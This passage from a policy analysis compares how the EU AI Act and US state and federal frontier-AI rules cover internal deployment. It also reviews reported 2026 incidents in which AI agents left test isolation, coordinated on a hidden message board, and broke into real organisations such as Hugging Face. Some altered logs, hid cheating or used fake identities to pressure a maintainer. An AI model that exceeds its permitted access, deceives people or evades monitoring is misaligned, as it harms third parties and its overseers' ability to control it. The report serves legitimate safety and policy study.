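Pistillo reads the Act's exemption for scientific research narrowly, because it requires research to be the "sole purpose" and because Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which the Act does cover. Pistillo bases the distinction on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, under which scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while scaling up a production process is product-oriented. By analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific, while improving the method for training the company's next model would be product-oriented.

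Pistillo admits that the analogy is limited. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on a very large scale, and EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. A company that built a very powerful model solely for research would have a better claim to the exemption than one that also sold it, although from a safety point of view it should have a weaker one.

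### The 2026 amendments

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, left these questions open. It made many changes to the Act, including a ban on "nudification" apps, but did not amend Articles 2(1), 2(6), 2(8), 3(9) or 3(11). The law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the Commission's guidelines up to July 2026. Of those listed, only the July 2025 guidelines cover the scope of the duties for general-purpose models.

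Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. The European Union also gave the AI Office new powers over most AI systems developed by the same company as the model inside them. Officials can enter the company's business premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms during an inspection. They can also inspect remotely and order the company to give them access to its AI systems. These powers cover companies that use their own systems as well as those that sell them.

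On paper, that looks much like a factory inspectorate. But the inspectors cannot enter an office in California, and they can only enforce existing duties, so the scope provisions limit their power over in-house research systems.

### Sorrel under the Act

Sorrel trains its model in California, and its staff use it there. We assume that training takes more than 10²⁵ operations and that Sorrel has always planned to sell the model in the EU in July.

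Sorrel's first duty, which comes before January, is to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. The notice will show how much computing power Sorrel expects to use, but not that its staff and AI agents will rely on the model from January.

Sorrel's internal use begins in January, but it takes place outside the EU, so Sorrel has not put a system into service there. If Sorrel gave two engineers in Dublin access to the same system, the Act would apply on Pistillo's reading, even though using the model in Dublin would make it no more dangerous. Keeping the model in California also does little to protect Europeans, since a thief could run stolen weights from anywhere and an escaped agent could attack a European company over the internet.

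In March Sorrel lets the model launch training runs. This does not trigger obligations under the Act's scope provisions. If Sorrel has signed the Code, it should first determine that the risk is acceptable, and the Commission's guidelines call for more thorough checks before a key decision, which this surely is. But Sorrel does not need anyone's permission, and the AI Office may first learn of the decision from the Model Report for the July launch. If Sorrel dropped its European launch in June, it could argue that it had never been a provider and had never had any obligations under the Act.

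The July sale removes most of the doubt about whether the risk duties apply to the version that customers get. Whether they also apply to the stronger version depends on how Sorrel made it. If Sorrel developed it from the same pre-training run as the version on sale, the Commission's guidelines treat the two as one model, and the duties would cover both, even though no customer will ever use the stronger version.

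If the stronger version came from a fresh pre-training run, it is a separate model. It counts as placed on the EU market only if its work is essential to Sorrel's products or services, or affects people's rights in the EU. Developers start fresh runs from time to time anyway, so the Act could easily cover an older, weaker model that Sorrel already sells but not its most capable research model.

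## United States statutes and bills, sorted by what triggers each duty

Sorrel could avoid most of its duties under the EU's AI Act by never launching in Europe. But in California, a company's duties can begin when it starts a large enough training run, even if it never sells the model.

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws on frontier AI. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies from January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* became law in July 2026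 and takes effect in stages, in January 2027 and January 2028.

One description will mostly do for the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, because New York and Illinois copied whole paragraphs from California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized". For frontier AI, that seems more accurate than the "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws that Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

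### Who has duties

The laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the heavier duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

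Neither definition mentions release, but sales still matter because of the revenue test. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence, might train the most capable model in the world and, without other income or a rich affiliate, still not count as a large developer. It would still have to report serious incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety plan or tell any state how it used its models internally. It also would not face the laws' civil penalties for failing to report an incident, because those apply only to large developers.

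New York's RAISE Act originally used a test based on computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The three laws address "catastrophic risk". This means a material and foreseeable risk that the way a company develops, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The legislators plainly had more than customers in mind, since they included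 storage and use as well as deployment.

### What triggers the state duties

All three laws define "deploy" more narrowly, as to "make a frontier model available to a third party" who can use, change or copy it, or combine it with other software. Giving outsiders the model mainly to help develop or evaluate it does not count, and Illinois adds research to that exception. A company can therefore share a model with contractors and testers for months without deploying it.

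Only one of the main duties depends on deployment:

| Trigger | Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Publish a transparency report on the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal use | Send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal use | Follow a published procedure for reviewing risks before using a model "extensively internally" | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
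| Being a large developer | Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Being a large developer | File a disclosure statement with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Being a large developer | Hire an independent auditor | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Being a large developer | Give safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally | Yes | No | Yes |
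| A critical safety incident | Report it to the state | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

The transparency report, a little like a product label, gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments in it and say how far outside evaluators took part. The company can publish the report on launch day without anyone's approval. Unlike the toy directive, the state laws contain no essential safety requirements that a model must meet before release.

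The framework matters more. In it, a large developer describes how it identifies dangerous abilities, reduces the risks, protects unreleased weights from theft, and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that SB 53 does not specify the standards or methods a framework must contain, but requires the company to follow what it has written. The state can therefore fine a company for breaking rules the company set itself. In California the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it.

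The framework and quarterly summary requirements both contain some loose wording. None of the laws defines "extensively". The summaries cover "any assessment" of the risk from internal use, so a company that carried out no assessment would have nothing to summarise, although it might be breaking its own framework. California also lets the developer replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" by telling the state in writing, while New York and Illinois require the regulator's agreement.

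New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The state does not judge the company's fitness, as it would for a licence. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The regulator may ask for more, but neither law requires the company to name its models.

The Illinois audit is new in American law. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), California and New York have no equivalent. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid note-taking. The auditor reports on whether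 the developer complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework, so a developer that carefully followed a weak framework could pass.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

The duty to report incidents does not depend on release either, and the official reporting form must ask whether the incident was associated with internal use. But the definition of a "critical safety incident" limits what must be reported. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and the same condition applies to loss of control of a model. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts, but on the natural reading that means harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

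Under these provisions, a developer that discovered the theft of its best model would not have to report it until somebody was injured, even though the best time to tell the authorities is before that happens. The injury might come months later, or nobody might connect it to the theft.

One part of the definition requires no injury. A developer must report a model that uses deception to subvert the developer's own controls or monitoring, if the behavior shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurred outside a test designed to provoke it. This part covers the danger that most worries people who study internal deployment, but not an AI agent that breaks into another company's network and steals data without deceiving its developer.

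### Sorrel's year under the state laws

Suppose it is 2028, when all three laws apply in full, and Sorrel does all its training and research in California.

Sorrel already has duties when the year begins. It has published a framework, and it must have told its safety staff about their right to report dangers to the Attorney General. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents have that right. An engineer without those responsibilities who sees something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of SB 53 violations.

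In January, when staff and AI agents start using the new model, Sorrel has to follow its framework's procedure for deciding on extensive internal use. Use by the whole company must surely count as extensive, though a company could set a higher threshold in its framework. Sorrel doesn't have to notify anyone. California's Office of Emergency Services might learn something about the model from the next quarterly summary, which is confidential.

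Sorrel's decision in March to let the model launch training runs triggers no duty under any of the statutes. If Sorrel promised in its framework to reassess a model before giving it new permissions, it must do so. If it made no such promise and did no assessment, the April summary could leave the change out. A law like COMAH would have required Sorrel to give notice before making the change.

If the model tampers with its monitoring logs in May and hides this from staff, Sorrel may have to report this to California within 15 days. Sorrel would have to decide for itself whether the episode showed a "materially increased" risk.

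In July, Sorrel publishes its transparency report and starts selling the restricted version. That version then comes under New York's law, which applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Sorrel needs current disclosure statements in both New York and Illinois by July.

The stronger version never needs a transparency report, and New York's law does not apply to it unless someone develops or runs it there. In California, however, Sorrel's framework must cover it, and Sorrel must summarise any assessment of the risks of using it and report any critical incident involving it. It does not matter whether the stronger version came from a fresh pre-training run, though that might be decisive under the EU's Act. Outside its section on disclosure statements, the Illinois law has no limit like New York's, so the Illinois auditor might well also examine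 how Sorrel handles the stronger version.

If Sorrel cancelled its July launch, it would have one fewer report to produce. Its other California duties would continue as long as its earlier products kept its revenue above $500 million.

### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

In a January 2026 study, which predates New York's final amendment and the Illinois law, Kwon and Casper compared how four sets of rules treat internal deployment: the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice, SB 53, the RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. They found three gaps in all four and traced them to assumptions inherited from product law.

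**Unclear scope.** The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is their clearest example. It would require anyone developing an advanced AI system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" to take part in a federal evaluation programme, and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system. But the bill defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban would not affect a company that kept its system in-house, even though the scheming and loss of control that evaluators would look for are at least as worrying inside a developer as outside.

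Kwon and Casper's main complaint about the scope of the state laws was that "extensively" is undefined. That complaint is still fair, and Illinois has since copied the wording. But the word affects only the procedure for reviewing risks before a decision, though Kwon and Casper sometimes write as if it determined whether the laws cover internal use at all. The duty to manage risks from internal use and the quarterly summary requirement apply to any internal use, extensive or not.

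**Fixed assessments of changing systems.** A company can keep changing an internal model and make several variants of it, because no customers need it to stay the same. Kwon and Casper object that quarterly summaries give only "periodic snapshots of moving targets", and that the company decides which changes between summaries are big enough to disclose.

The wording of the statutes widens this gap. A framework must explain when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", but those disclosures are transparency reports, which a company owes only when it deploys a model. So even a strict definition of a substantial change would not oblige Sorrel to disclose anything about a model it used only internally.

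**Regulators' lack of information.** A regulator normally determines whether its rules cover a company, then demands documents and checks compliance. Kwon and Casper argue that this sequence fails for internal systems, because the regulator needs to know about a system's training and abilities to establish jurisdiction, and may have no power to demand that information until it has done so. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let officials ask for a model's weights, but they would need to know which company to ask. A company might run a powerful system internally for years before a whistleblower or a release revealed it.

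They credited New York with partly solving this by making developers register, but observed that registration does not show which systems a company has. They also found that regulators in both states would get summaries without the underlying data and would have no independent way to check them. This is still true in California. New York's regulator now has express power to consider further reporting requirements by regulation, so it could ask for more without new legislation. In Illinois, audits will provide some independent checking from 2028, although the state will see only a redacted version of the auditor's report.

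Kwon and Casper offer several remedies but do not choose between them. One is to base duties on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. They consider this well targeted, but regulators would depend on the company's own account. Another is a mechanical threshold, such as the total computing power a company may use to run a model before duties begin. That would be easier to check, but it might catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

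They also suggest barring a company from releasing products until it shows that it complies with the rules on internal use. This would enforce a rule about conduct with the strongest sanction available under a product rule. It could work well on Sorrel, which wants to sell a model in July, but a regulator could not use it to pressure a developer with nothing to sell.

### What a report on internal use should contain

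The state laws leave the content of an internal-use assessment almost entirely to the developer. Maheshwari, O'Brien and two colleagues tried to fill this gap in 2026 with *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The guide proposes one reporting standard that would satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. Its main audience is the developers' own safety teams.

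Their most useful proposal is that a developer should write a risk report whenever it deploys a "substantially more capable or riskier" model internally, and that the report should argue that the model is safe to deploy. A report due on a fixed schedule can easily come too late. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, so a company that writes summaries every three months could start and finish a similar period of internal use between two of them.

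The guide treats harm as requiring three risk factors together with at least one of two "threat vectors", and the report should give indicators for each combination. To limit the work, a company can generally confine the report to its most capable or highest-risk internal model. Indicators about insider threats should mostly go to regulators in confidence, which makes sense because publishing how a company monitors its staff would help anyone trying to evade that monitoring.

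Maheshwari and colleagues write that the legal frameworks require companies to produce internal-use risk reports describing safeguards and remaining risks. This overstates what the American statutes require, which is only that a company summarize whatever assessments it has made and comply with its own framework. A developer could do much less than the guide recommends without breaking the law.

Under the guide, Sorrel would write one report in January, when it deploys the new model internally, and another for the stronger version. It is less certain that Sorrel would need a report in March, when the model gets permission to launch training runs. But a model that can do so is arguably "riskier", and a sensible safety team would write the report before granting the permission.

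### Federal proposals

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by early December 2026. The federal texts are bills, drafts and promises, and they use a wider range of triggers than the state laws do:

| Text | Status | What the main duties depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Senate bill, September 2025 | Developing an advanced system, but with the sanction at release |
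| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | House discussion draft, June 2026 | Being a large developer |
| FRONTIER Act (original version) | House bill, July 2026 | The developer's size |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Senate bill | Release |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | House discussion draft | Internal deployment, release and the pace of development |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary commitments, September 2026 | Having signed it |

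Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on that bill or on two other Senate proposals, Kennedy's "kill switch" and Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence.

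The Great American AI Act draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. This wording could have caused problems for California, because the duties in SB 53 that begin before release look most like rules on development. The state might have been able to defend the law's transparency report as a rule about products on sale. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

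Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin followed it in July with the FRONTIER Act, with Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with the developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. The bill would also have required model cards, public descriptions of a model's abilities and limits. Like the state laws, it had a few rules for the product and more for the company.

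By December, Trahan had published a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with the MONITOR and SAFE proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation programme and allow the government to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three because it would not set binding federal safety standards.

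Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest of the American texts to pure product law. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, as drug companies do for a new medicine, and independent organisations would check the model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Latham & Watkins note that the president set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models by executive order in June 2026. On this description, Sorrel would need approval for its July launch, but not for using the model in January or for anything it did with the stronger version.

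The SAFE AI Act draft would reach much further into the company. Government evaluators would work inside AI developers and test models before both internal and external deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body in the Commerce Department, could make a company set and follow limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing its models. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a company could have to pay if its in-house agent hacked a stranger, even if the company had sold nothing.

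Under this draft, evaluators would have to test Sorrel's model before Sorrel could start using it in January. The permission Sorrel granted in March might break a limit on automated research. It is less clear what the government could do about a bad test result in January, because Hashim and colleagues describe the Commerce Secretary's ordinary power as one to block release. The Secretary could also issue emergency orders to halt work, and that power would take effect almost immediately. Most other measures would take effect after 18 months, so even a law enacted in December 2026 would not have applied in full until the middle of 2028.

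The commitments in the White House Accord are less demanding but due sooner. AI companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and the law firm Arnold & Porter, in a November 2026 alert called *What's In A Name?*, describes the commitments as voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know exactly what the auditors should check. A company that missed the deadline would not be breaking a law, though it would be breaking a public promise to the president, which may matter a good deal to it.

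### How much of this is product law

The term "product law" describes the MONITOR Act well. It partly describes the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because the bill's main sanction depends on release but its duty to take part in evaluations does not. It describes the state laws poorly. Their only duty that begins at release is weaker than anything in the toy directive, because a developer only has to publish a report and no official can refuse or recall the model.

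Most of the important duties in these laws fall on a company because of its size and its training runs, which makes the laws partly a form of entity-based regulation. Some of the thinking still comes from product law. California's legislators wrote in the preamble to SB 53 that incident reporting helps to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI, although the reporting duty they created also covers internal use. The duty to disclose substantial modifications still applies only to models that a company deploys.

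These state laws are more like the rules that require companies to be truthful with investors than the rules for toys or chemical works. A large developer must publish a policy, follow it, avoid misleading statements about it and, in Illinois, pay an auditor to check. The critics' complaint about late triggers therefore applies less to California's law than to the EU's. SB 53 already applies to Sorrel in January, but it lets Sorrel decide how much risk is acceptable and gives the state no power to stop the company from going ahead in March.

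## What has happened inside developers before release

The available figures suggest that developers use models well before releasing them, and give them more than minor jobs in the meantime, so a late trigger could do harm. In 2026, several models broke into outside organisations' systems during testing. Most of the evidence comes from the developers' own accounts.

### What models do before release

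OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house for about six months before releasing it, and Anthropic used Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it.

Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before using it more widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that, by Anthropic's account, the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. A short review could hardly test the long, networked tasks that concerned Anthropic most. If Sorrel had to send a regulator a safety report in January, the report might be based on little more than a review like this, so the regulator would need another report in February.

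Models also do much of the developers' own work. Anthropic said in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's October report *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Engineers still direct and review that work.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic relied on ratings by its own models, so the exact figure deserves some caution, though the increase is easier to believe. Anthropic also said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by April its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its traditional access controls and monitoring.

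### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious known incident began while OpenAI was training several research models in May and June 2026, none of which it planned to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another on a message board. One team noticed some of this in late May. But when the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and restarted its cybersecurity tests, and within days the agents had a new message board.

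In these tests, each agent had to find a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. From 10 July they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its internal systems. They also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring system would reject them.

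*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. An internal OpenAI research model did most of the damage, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI connected it to the intrusion the next day. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It later added that the agents had used four accounts on other online services.

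Some experts thought the headlines about a "rogue" AI were overblown. The day after the announcement, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quoted the security professor Alan Woodward: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." The transcripts that OpenAI published in August complicate this view, because some agents noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while others refused to take part. The disagreement matters less for a safety law than it might seem, because Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of the test, whatever the agents thought they were doing.

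In response, OpenAI restricted access to the research model, paused some of its training and required monitoring of agents' reasoning in many more tests. It also wrote clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. It acknowledged that it had run these tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but the outside investigators did not check it. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the extent of the breach, and they looked almost entirely at one week in July.

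### One contractor, four developers

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. All three incidents involved test systems run by Irregular, an outside firm. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

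Three models were involved. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a website, and 15 real systems ran it before the site's security checks removed it. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it realised that its target was not part of the exercise. By the end of July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

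Anthropic first attributed these incidents mainly to a badly configured test. In September it revised that explanation, and now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their task recklessly. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model still attacked unless that evidence was unambiguous.

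The two explanations suggest different precautions. An inspector could find an open internet connection before a test, but a reckless model would still be reckless when the company used it for other work.

Google had a similar problem in May. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the Gemini model got into three companies' systems during another of Irregular's tests, in which a fictional company shared its name with a real one. Gemini used login details it had guessed or found, and stopped once it identified the companies as real. Google contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests.

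Irregular says that it told the developers in late July, but Google did not publicly confirm the incidents until 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026) reports that Google had not disclosed them earlier because it did not consider the episode an example of "misalignment". Google called it a case of mistaken identity. Even if that is a fair description of the model's behaviour, three companies were still broken into.

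Irregular has since confirmed that the breaches in its tests of models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all came from the same issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the episode was therefore largely a supplier-management problem rather than four companies independently losing control of their models. The incident involving OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face was separate, because those agents broke out of a test environment that OpenAI itself ran.

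Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Under these rules, partners should seal the test environment by default, check it before each evaluation, tell the model what is off limits and monitor it as it works. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, since models given an impossible task are more likely to look for one outside the test environment.

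### A test run by a government

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, covers a hacking exercise in late July 2026 that seven models attempted 122 times in total. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI gave the agents internet access, which a capable human attacker would also have, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

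In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI's security team spotted unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the project, contacted others who were affected, and published its report on 4 August. AISI is now building monitoring that can block such actions as they happen, and open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

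*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated replays that tested whether Mythos 5 simply believed everyone it encountered was part of the exercise. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

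Mythos 5 was not strictly unreleased, either. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offered it to invited organisations for defensive security work, without the filters on the sister model it sold more widely. "Before release" can therefore be vague, because some outsiders may have a model long before the public does.

### Which duties would have applied

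The table lists four simple rules, each with a different trigger. The site rule is like COMAH and puts duties on whoever runs a place where a sufficiently dangerous model is kept or tested.

| Case | Duty triggered by sale | Duty triggered by internal use | Duty on whoever runs a site | Duty on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No. OpenAI never planned to release the main model. | Doubtful. The agents were in training or under test. | Yes | Yes |
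| Anthropic's cases | Not yet. These were tests before release. | Doubtful, since the models were under test. | Only if the site included Irregular's systems, or Irregular had its own duties. | Yes |
| Google's cases | Not yet. These were also tests before release. | Doubtful, since the model was under test. | Only if the site included Irregular's systems, or Irregular had its own duties. | Yes |
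| AISI's test | Perhaps for Anthropic, because invited customers had Mythos 5, but not for AISI. | No. Anthropic was not using the model. | Yes, if the law bound government bodies. | Not for AISI. Anthropic would have duties, but it did not run the test. |

Extending product law to cover internal use might still have missed every one of these cases, because a company that tests a model is not necessarily relying on it for its own work. Kwon and Casper likewise treat internal deployment as separate from development. Legislators can fix this simply by writing "train" and "test" into the rule's trigger as well as "use".

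Duties triggered by a sale can also apply to what a developer did before it. The European Commission treats the AI Act's risk duties as starting when pre-training begins, so they could cover Anthropic's and Google's tests if the models later reached the EU market. They would not cover OpenAI's research model unless its internal use met the Commission's criteria.

Developers run the kind of hacking tests involved in these incidents largely to learn which safeguards a model needs before release. A product law that demanded more evidence before a sale would probably lead to more such tests, often with the safeguards off, and would not by itself make anyone run them safely. This is a reason to add rules about testing rather than to reduce testing.

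A site rule could have applied to OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. If the law had required operators to report a breach of containment, OpenAI might have had to report what its staff saw in late May, about six weeks before the attack. But the people responsible for reporting would have had to know about it, and at OpenAI the information did not reach the leaders who dealt with the July outage.

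Irregular's tests show that it can be hard to decide where an AI site ends. A model may run on the developer's computers while the agent acts through a contractor's systems, where somebody has left the internet connection open. A regulator who inspected only the developer's datacentre could miss the open connection.

Duties on developers would have applied most widely, and those in California's SB 53 already applied. SB 53's duties did not prevent these incidents, although nobody can tell how many others they prevented. Its incident-reporting duty would not have covered most of them. None is known to have injured anyone, so developers would have had to report an incident only if a model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

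OpenAI's case might have qualified. Greenblatt describes agents that tried to alter logs and disguise their cheating, though they seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. In Anthropic's four cases, the company found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 tried to deceive strangers.

A law written only for companies that train models could easily miss AISI's test. AISI did not train or sell Mythos 5, but it controlled the features of the test that made the attack possible. A rule for anyone who runs a powerful model with its safeguards off could cover OpenAI, Irregular and AISI.

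### How common such incidents are

Nobody can calculate a useful rate from these cases. Agents acted against real targets in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or about 8%, but AISI had given them a hacking task and an open internet connection. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible. Anthropic's first review found six such runs among 141,006, but its models had no internet access in most of the tests, so the low figure is little reassurance about how they would behave with access. AISI says it cannot tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

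These cases also cover only part of what worries the critics. They concern the risk from an AI's own behaviour, not METR's other two routes to harm, insider misuse and theft. None of them arose while a model was doing automated research, the use that critics fear most.

The share of incidents that companies never disclose is unknown, but the disclosed cases suggest it is substantial. Anthropic found its first three cases only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Its initial search missed a fourth, from January, which it found in August while gathering records for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. Few companies will have searched as thoroughly, and the organisations that Anthropic's models had broken into had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not have reported them.

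*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had disclosed six more incidents and was introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally. The six incidents arose during the training and evaluation of unreleased models and included hiding errors and misusing credentials, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Until companies do so using a common definition, the count will depend on what each company decides to disclose. Google, for example, decided that a break-in was not misalignment and need not be disclosed.

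It is also unclear whether the harm will grow as models improve. In July Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because its latest model had stopped by itself. When researchers later replayed that incident from different points, the model usually kept attacking, so the fact that it stopped the first time may have been luck. However, in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic warns that models may behave differently in the real world than in a simulation.

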